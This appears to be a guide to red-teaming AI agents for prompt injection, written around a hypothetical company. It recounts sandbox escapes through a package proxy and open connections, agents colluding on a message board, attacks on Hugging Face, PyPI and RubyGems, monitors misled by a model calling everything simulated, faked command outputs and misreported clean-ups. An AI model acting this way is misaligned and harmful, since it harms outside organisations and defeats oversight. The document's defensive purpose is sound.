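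Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts based on the chain of thought are probably too low.

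A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the results of a prompt injection test in either direction. A model that notices an artificial company with three employees and one suspicious email might be more careful than it would be in real use, and so look safer than it is. Or it might decide that nothing in the environment is real and do something it would otherwise refuse. The second problem may affect AISI's result for Astra, because a language model simulated everything Astra saw. If Astra guessed this, its attacks may be less alarming than they look, although a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation can still do damage.

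In 2025, Anthropic reported direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can make its results look better. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers described suppressing patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, after which the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. The size of this effect in an ordinary prompt injection test is unknown.

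OpenAI's main answer is to make tests resemble real use. It reran more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and looked for misconduct, and Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than results from invented scenarios, because tasks taken from real work are harder to recognise as tests. But OpenAI identified the misconduct by reading the chain of thought, and it reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

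Rerunning ordinary tasks also doesn't measure resistance to attack, because few of them contain planted instructions. Marlow could combine the two approaches by taking 50 tasks from its developers' records and running each with the planted price list in two settings: a copy of a real project with its usual clutter and history, and a bare project with invented names. If the assistant sends out code much more often in the realistic copy, the bare setting has made it look safer than it is, and Marlow should give less weight to any earlier results from similar settings. The team should judge both sets of runs from the mail and network logs, which record what the assistant did even when its reasoning doesn't reveal it.

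## Getting permission to test agents in live systems

Most of the tests in Marlow's plan can run on a copy of the assistant, with fake data and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages. A few have to run on the live system, where they could damage real work or reach other companies' computers. The team therefore needs written permission before it starts, and Marlow's own signature may not be enough.

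### What a copy leaves out

Testing a copy of the assistant gives good evidence about whether the real one obeys planted text, provided both have the same model, standing instructions and tools. It gives weaker evidence about permissions, because whoever builds the copy will probably give its mail account the rights listed in the documentation. The real account may have more, perhaps because someone gave it a week's access to the sales inbox and forgot to revoke it.

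| What the team wants to know | What a copy shows | What the live system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant obeys the planted price list | Most of the answer | Little |
| What the mail account can reach | Only the rights its builder gave it | Rights that have built up over time |
| What the assistant can do with its services together | Only the connections somebody wrote down | Forgotten connections to other systems |
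| How old memories affect the assistant | Only what the team copies, which may include private data | The assistant's full history |
| Whether anyone would notice an attack | Which alerts go off | Whether staff see the alerts and how fast they act |

Marlow can close some of these gaps without an attack by exporting the permission settings of the live accounts, comparing them with the copy's and correcting the copy. The team can then do its hundreds of repeated runs on the copy and only a handful on the live system, mainly to see whether the mail controls work and whether anyone responds.

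### *Agents of Chaos*

Testers can also give agents real services without connecting them to a real business. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this with six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and a place in a group chat. The agents could run commands freely, and some had administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, often by posing as someone with no authority over them.

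The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. By inventing a deadline, one researcher got an agent to list 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then to hand over the text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but gave away the whole email that contained it. That leak harmed nobody because Shapira and colleagues had made up both the number and the agent's supposed owner.

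Several failures took days to develop or depended on more than one agent. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, a small amount of computing, but they also wrote a new skill for coordinating with each other, which an inventory made before the test would not have included.

The agents' reports about their own work were sometimes wrong. A researcher asked one agent to delete an email containing a fictional password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup and reported that the password was gone. The agent could no longer use its mail, but the email was still in the account on the provider's website.

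Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can happen, which takes only a single case. Their study doesn't show how common the failures are. The agents also had more freedom than a careful company would allow, and they ran on early software whose scheduled tasks often failed to start. Some attacks didn't work, including a request for help with forging email.

For Marlow, the study is useful for its setting, because a short test with one user would have missed the nine-day conversation and most of the trouble with strangers giving orders. One agent also published a post that named six researchers without their consent, which shows that isolating a machine doesn't isolate its accounts.

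### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how and when they may attack it, and when they must stop. Under NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, these rules authorize testers to carry out the agreed actions without asking permission each time. Marlow's rules for a live run of the price list test might look like this.

| Item | Marlow's rule |
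|---|---|
| In scope | One developer's machine, the assistant on it, and the test accounts |
| Out of scope | Customer data, other staff's machines, and all systems that belong to other companies |
| Accounts and data | Accounts made for the test, and fake files that each contain a unique marker |
| Limits on actions | No deleting, no public posts or packages, and no email except to two test addresses |
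| Time | Weekday mornings for two weeks |
| Contact on duty | A named engineer who can disconnect the assistant at once, and a deputy |
| Stop conditions | The assistant opens real customer data or contacts an unlisted address, or neither contact answers |
| Clean-up | Restore the machine, close the test accounts, and check for anything the assistant left behind |

The markers are random strings that appear nowhere else, so if one turns up in the mail log, the team knows which fake file the assistant tried to send. Real files would also work, but the test itself could leak them.

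A new test account with minimal permissions would hide the problem that justified a live test. Marlow should therefore copy the real account's permissions to the test account, then block access to customer records separately. If it can't block that access without changing the other permissions, the team should list what the real account can reach and run the attack only on the copy of the system.

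The contact on duty must be able to tell the test from a real attack, since an outsider might attack in the same week. The testers should therefore give the contact their network addresses and a log of what they do. If Marlow wants to find out whether the staff who watch for alerts notice the test, it needn't tell them about it, but the contact must be able to stop them from calling the police.

Written limits bind only the people who sign them, so if the team uses an automated attacker, Marlow's network also has to enforce the limits by blocking every address that isn't on the list. Models sometimes overstep such limits, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models getting into the systems of three real organisations.

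Deleting the fake files isn't enough to clean up after a test. When a researcher asked an agent in Shapira and colleagues' study to watch a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Marlow's team should record the machine's running programs, scheduled tasks, memory files and skills before the test and compare them afterwards, rather than rely on the assistant's own account of what it removed.

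### Components that belong to someone else

Marlow's managers can authorise attacks on Marlow's systems, but not on the company that hosts its code, the developer of its mail tool server or the website that supplies its price list, even though the inventory lists all three as risks. Paying for a service doesn't normally give a customer the right to attack it.

The team can ask for permission, and a large supplier may have a standard process for such requests, but a stranger with an account on a skill registry may never reply. Most of Marlow's questions, though, are about what its own assistant would do if a supplier turned malicious, and the team can answer those by testing the assistant against a stand-in supplier that Marlow controls.

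| Component | Whose systems a careless test could affect | What Marlow can test instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code tool server | The code host's | A server on Marlow's network that offers the same tools and returns planted text |
| Mail tool server | The developer's, npm's and those of other users | An altered copy on a private registry |
| Cloud price skill | The author's website | A copy of the skill that reads a price list on Marlow's own web server |
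| Report skill | The skill registry's and those of other users | An altered copy that the team installs from a folder |
| Model | The small firm's and Hugging Face's | An altered copy of the file on a disconnected machine |

A private registry is a package site that only the company's machines can use. Verdaccio, a free program, runs one for npm packages. The team can put a harmless stand-in for a malicious update of the mail tool server there and see whether a developer's machine installs it at startup. Many private registries fetch a package from the public site when they don't have it, so the team should switch that off for the test packages. It should check the licence before altering somebody else's code, though open-source licences generally allow this.

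Publishing the test component on a public registry would be more realistic, but it would involve strangers. The researcher who put a poisoned but harmless skill on OpenClaw's registry in January 2026 showed that people would install such a skill quickly and with little checking, which a private copy couldn't have shown. But the sixteen people who ran it hadn't agreed to take part, and a mistake in the skill could have harmed them. Marlow only needs to know about its own machines, so it has no good reason to take that risk.

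The same applies to package names that a model makes up. If the team registers one of these names on npm to test the assistant, other companies' agents might request it too. A safer test records the names the assistant requests and has the private registry supply a harmless package.

Testing with a stand-in can't show how well a supplier protects its own systems. Marlow could use its imitation of the code tool server to show that the assistant obeys a poisoned tool description, but not to find out whether an outsider could break into the host and poison the real description. To learn that, Marlow has to rely on the host's own test reports or on outside researchers whom the host has invited to test its systems.

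### Bug bounties and safe harbour

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for flaws they report. Its rules serve as rules of engagement for people the company has never met, so the exclusions matter as much as the rewards. The four companies below set different limits for agents. The rows for Google and Microsoft describe their terms as of late 2025.

| Company | Accepts | Excludes or restricts |
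|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted text that reliably hijacks a user's agent or leaks the user's data; other agent actions that could plausibly cause material harm | Hijackings that work less than half the time; jailbreaks; tool server tests that break a third party's terms |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code; in a separate programme, universal jailbreaks | In the main programme, jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
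| Google | Attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions or leak data | Jailbreaks and other problems with content |
| Microsoft | Copilot flaws that affect other users; critical flaws in outside code that affect Microsoft's online services | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as conventional security flaws. A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This rule keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works one time in five is still a serious threat because the attacker can keep trying.

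The announcement doesn't specify a number of trials. A researcher whose attack works 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of seeing fewer than five successes in ten trials, so running more than ten would be sensible. OpenAI also requires tests of MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third party involved. Researchers can probably meet that condition most easily by using their own tool server.

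Anthropic's main bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with what Anthropic's models write, but Anthropic invites researchers to report those by email. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A tool description that makes Claude send out a file doesn't fit neatly into either programme, because the model's behaviour causes a data leak. Anyone planning such a test should ask Anthropic first.

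Microsoft's terms are unusual in covering third-party code, which suits supply chain research. In December 2025 the company announced that it would pay for a critical flaw in a third-party or open-source component if the flaw directly affected its online services. The terms don't give anyone permission to attack the supplier's servers.

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means to help. Many bug bounties therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, though that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

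A safe harbour covers only the company that offers it. GitHub, for instance, warns researchers that it cannot authorise testing on behalf of third parties. If a report turns out to affect a third party, GitHub withholds even anonymous details until that party promises in writing not to sue the researcher or contact the police about the report.

Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. A company needs some power like this, or a thief could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. But it means researchers can't be certain of protection in advance, particularly where the rules are unclear about suppliers.

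### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) states that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software used for tasks such as sales and administration. By Cathedral's account, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

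This case shows how two parties can disagree about a test that one of them had invited. It isn't evidence about how well AI agents resist attack, because the agents were the attackers.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic user account records. The fullest account of its reply is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Anthropic cut off the access, informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

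Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software. Both this account and the 12-hour figure could be correct if the 12 hours cover only the second stage. But the two accounts give different impressions of Anthropic's security, and Cathedral could clarify this by publishing when it started counting the 12 hours.

According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not fully follow the bounty rules or disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Both statements could be true, since a tester who opens very few records can still enter a system that the rules exclude or omit something from the report.

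The press accounts don't identify which rule Anthropic means. It could be one in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which in December 2025 excluded any system that a third party owned, operated or controlled, even under an Anthropic domain. The terms may have been different ten months later. Even the December wording is hard to apply to Anthropic's salary records in a supplier's software, because the data is Anthropic's but the system is not.

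Cathedral has a good argument that the exclusion, if it applied, would have hidden a real weakness, because criminals don't limit their attacks to systems a company owns. The Washington Post invited Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding-agent company Cognition, to review the report. He concluded that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but said every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems. Cathedral also notified the affected suppliers and did not name them publicly.

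Anthropic has the better case on how much the findings prove. Cathedral argues in its draft that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Its agents showed that such weaknesses exposed business records and staff messages, but nothing made public shows that the agents could have gone on to take a model. The messages about advanced models might be valuable to a foreign competitor, depending on their contents, which neither side has released.

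Anthropic's monitoring also deserves some credit. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. The statement doesn't give the time between the first entry and the first alert, which a defender would most want to know.

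Both companies have a commercial interest in their own version of events. Anthropic has customers to reassure. 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral sells security tools to government and business, and that three federal agencies had recently hired it.

An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by comparing Anthropic's server logs with the logs of Cathedral's agents. The comparison would show which systems the agents entered, how many records they opened and whether Cathedral reported it all. Cathedral's staff may not know everything the agents did if they relied on the agents' summaries. That is a reason for Marlow to require complete logs from any tester who uses agents. Marlow's rules should also state, for each supplier, whether testers may enter Marlow's account and how many records they may open to prove they got in.

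## Keeping the test from harming outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, not red-teaming agents as targets.

The incidents still matter to Marlow because a team that red-teams an agent needs the same kind of test environment. The team puts a capable model in a sandbox, gives it tools, may switch off some safeguards, and runs it hundreds of times. The test environment has its own supply chain because it includes parts that other people wrote or set up, such as the isolation software, the server that supplies packages, and sometimes a whole practice network from a contractor. OpenAI's models got out through a package server, and Anthropic's models got out through a contractor's network that should have had no internet connection.

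### OpenAI's sandbox and its package proxy

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a particular software flaw. In the isolation design described in OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own container, with no direct route to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the containers use a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies for internal use. The proxy was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

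Marlow's private registry would serve much the same purpose. But a proxy that fetches packages needs an outside connection, and OpenAI's agents could all send requests to theirs. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. The first warning signs appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
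| 8 May | In a training run, an agent that couldn't open files it needed tried to attack the proxy | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes on the proxy | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the proxy | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the proxy and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
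| 4–6 July | Their traffic made the proxy crash | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the proxy and told JFrog about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again by another route | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response until the following week |
| 19–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop ExploitGym, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

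Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff had worked out that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and move around the network, but they let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. During a hacking test, responders can easily explain away an alarm about hacking, so they have to check whether the target belongs to the exercise, which OpenAI's proxy did not.

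Few others seem to have learned what the on-call staff knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI repaired the weakness that agents had used to take over the proxy, but agents found another in only about a day.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet, including some for services other than Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or products.

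The agents also attacked the supply chain of the test itself. On 9 July, they got the proxy to store their own program image under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the substitute. If a red team shares one package server between many runs, one run could corrupt the results of the next in the same way.

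### Tasks that nobody could solve

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended any task to be impossible, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit a given flaw.

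Reasoning time probably contributed too. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the discussion, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

Marlow could accidentally set an impossible task, such as a developer's request in the price list test that needs a package missing from the private registry. The assistant might give up, or it might look for the package somewhere it shouldn't. Marlow would learn something about the assistant from the second outcome, but the team should test for it deliberately, in an environment built for that.

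### Anthropic and Irregular

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, all in exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. In these exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the environment's setup and neither noticed the open connection.

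In four of the six runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

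The remaining run was a supply chain attack. Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise that told the fictional company's developers to install a package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

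Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so spot checks are unlikely to find such cases. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

The July figures were incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident, from January 2026. It involved a single run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brings the total to seven runs. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found them while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further cases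 as serious as the four.

Anthropic also revised its account of the incidents it already knew about. For the company with the matching name, the September account says that Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account did not mention. Companies that announce incidents quickly will often have to correct themselves. This is better for the victims than silence, but readers should look for the later version before quoting the first.

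### The uploads to RubyGems

RubyGems is the public package registry for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, someone flooded it with more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The purpose was unclear at the time, and the security company Socket listed several possibilities, including spam, a self-spreading program and a scraper that used the registry for storage. Many of the packages collected public information from UK local government websites.

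In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attribute the uploads to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. A detection program classified the packages it examined as entirely AI-written. The agents seem to have been looking things up on the web, and their methods resembled those of agents that had taken over a German wiki.

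Anyone can put "oai" in a package name, and AI-written code could come from almost any company's model. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is most convinced by the resemblance to the wiki case, because OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The attribution to OpenAI is probably right, but Kitts and colleagues worked from public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's logs.

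OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents that went looking for missing files during training runs on the same days in May. It doesn't mention these uploads, so it neither confirms nor disputes the attribution. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it.

Kitts and colleagues also found that the agents had tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw in the registry, but they don't know whether the attempt worked. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after someone else discovered it. If OpenAI had recognised its agents' part in this and reported it in May, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw sooner.

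If the attribution is correct, the RubyGems case is in one way closer to Marlow's situation than the other two cases are, because the agents' task was to look up information and nobody had asked them to hack anything.

### Who noticed, and how long outsiders waited

| Case | How agents reached outsiders | Who noticed | How long the outsiders waited to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A flaw in a package proxy | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 9 days from the start of the attack |
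| Anthropic's first three incidents | A connection that a contractor's environment left open | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | Three to four months for the earliest, which dates from April |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | The same kind of mistake | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | At least six months |
| RubyGems (attributed to OpenAI) | Not established | RubyGems saw the flood at once, and outside researchers identified the likely source | OpenAI had still not told RubyGems after four months, according to Willison's account |

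Hugging Face knew about the break-in without being told by OpenAI. It had published a report of the incident on 16 July and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was, so it lacked the logs that would show what the agents had taken.

Accounts of when OpenAI found out differ slightly. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, reports that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer, and made the connection on 20 July when the two companies compared stolen login details. In both accounts, OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving on its own network, but did not know where else they had been.

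By contrast, the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so they could not have started to repair the damage without being told. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It found the three incidents by the next day and sent notifications on 27 July.

Disclosure also matters to other users of the same software. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first named Artifactory publicly on 28 July, a week after it announced the incident. A short delay can be justified while the vendor prepares a fix, because naming a product with an unpatched flaw also helps attackers.

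### Checks to make before and during a test

OpenAI describes its changes in the technical report, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out practices that Anthropic now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Most of the checks below come from these two documents, while the checks on invented names and restarting follow from what went wrong.

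| When | Check | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | List every service the sandbox can reach, and everything those services can reach | OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, but the proxy did |
| Before | Try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open |
| Before | Block outgoing traffic at two points that don't depend on each other | Anthropic relied mainly on the environment's settings |
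| Before | Confirm that the agent can complete each task with what it has | Impossible tasks led agents to search for a way out |
| Before | Check invented company and package names against real ones | Claude attacked a real company with a fictional company's name |
| Before | State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt | Claude's prompts set no limits on where to look |
| Before | Keep login details that work elsewhere out of the sandbox, and don't share them between runs | Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login for the proxy |
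| During | Compare actions and network traffic with the agreed scope, and end any run that goes outside it | Anthropic found its incidents months later |
| During | Pause the test if nobody can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false | OpenAI's run continued after 27 June |
| During | After an escape, rebuild the environment and repeat every check before restarting | OpenAI's agents got out again about a day after the restart |

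Marlow can avoid the proxy problem in most of its tests. It knows which packages the assistant needs, so it can copy them into the sandbox beforehand instead of running a package server. The test in which the assistant chooses its own packages does need a registry. Marlow should run that registry on a machine with no outside connection, give each run a fresh copy, and let the assistant read from it but not write to it. Separate logins alone wouldn't be enough, because agents set up a new message board within days of OpenAI withdrawing the shared login in early July.

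Anthropic asks evaluators to look for less obvious escape routes by having the model itself inspect the sandbox's settings and then try to get out. The model should do this inside a second sandbox without internet access, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The exercise is worth doing, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because OpenAI's agents found their way out after many runs, partly by sharing what they had learned.

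Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Some tests need internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Marlow's live run also needs access, because the assistant has to reach the code host. Marlow should enforce the address limits in its rules of engagement and have someone watch the test while it runs.

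OpenAI says its present monitoring, which covers models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack and didn't stop it. A faster alert helps only if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the test and expects to use it. OpenAI now tells staff to pause when they can't rule out a real problem, and is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Marlow's rules of engagement already name an engineer who can disconnect the assistant, and could also require the test to end automatically if nobody answers.

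A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A rule that ends the run whenever the sandbox contacts an unlisted address would not depend on the model's statements.

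The test's records also need protection. METR found that agents had planted false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the examples it saw were small tests. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Marlow can avoid the question by logging network traffic on a separate machine that the assistant can't reach.

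### Operational failures or alignment failures

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An operational failure is a mistake in how people set up or ran a test, while an alignment failure is a model doing something its developers would not want because of the model itself. Claude had been told there was no internet, and it wrote in its reasoning that the systems it encountered were simulated.

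By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that it had acted recklessly.

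The research model that stopped its own attack also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

In OpenAI's case, METR found that agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined quickly. Their stated reasons included helping the group's research into cheating and a general willingness to help their peers.

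OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find answers to their tasks, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a general way to produce correct answers within hours, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the motive for the attack.

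METR's investigation has important limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and could not question the main model. OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the investigation did not cover the quality of its safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), who wrote Redwood's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was one of the three, so the summary does not independently confirm the findings. Greenblatt adds that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and that most came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

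There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented all of its incidents. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that its attack was unauthorised. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers get.

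But behaviour also varied between models in the same set-up. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet. Even so, Marlow can't retrain the models it tests, and a rate near 30% is far too high to rely on a model's judgement instead of blocking the connection.

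## Rating, reporting and fixing what is found

Suppose Marlow's team tests its copy of the assistant 100 times with the same planted price list, and in 3 runs the assistant emails a marked file to the testers' address. Reporting only that "the assistant can leak code" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell anyone what to change or how to recreate the same conditions for a retest.

| Field | Marlow's entry |
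|---|---|
| Component and version | The cloud price skill and its hash; also the model file's hash, the tool server versions and the assistant's standing instructions |
| Attacker's position | Controls the price list on the skill author's website, and nothing at Marlow |
| Attempts and successes | One wording, 100 runs; the file got out in 3 |
| Harm reached | One file from the developer's machine arrived at an outside address |
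| Conditions | The developer asks for a server cost estimate, and Marlow's mail controls are off |
| Evidence | The mail log with the file's marker, and full records of all 100 runs |
| Labels | ASI01, ASI04, CWE-1427 |

The harm row should contain only what the testers saw. If they believe the same attack could take all of Marlow's code, they should record that separately as an opinion.

### A flaw that appears in 3 runs of 100

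When a flaw appears every time, such as the mail tool server's automatic update, one demonstration proves it exists, and one clean startup after the fix is good evidence that it is gone.

The price list attack succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, so an engineer who tries it ten times has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The tester therefore has to report the 97 failures and the exact model and settings, and should tell the engineer to expect about 100 runs, which give a 95% chance of at least one success. The rate is also uncertain, because the results fit a true rate from about 1% to 8%.

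A low rate doesn't make the flaw minor, because whoever controls the price list can keep trying.

### Scoring the finding with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it and published the current edition, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, threat metrics cover whether attackers are using it, and environmental metrics cover the company's own circumstances. Supplemental metrics add background without changing the score.

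Sophos explains that version 3.1 gave each answer a numerical weight and put the weights into an equation. Version 4.0 instead sorts the answers into levels, looks up the combination of levels in a table of scores, and subtracts a little for answers milder than the worst in their level. Marlow's team might answer the base questions like this.

| Metric | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The price list comes from a website |
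| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no defence to get round |
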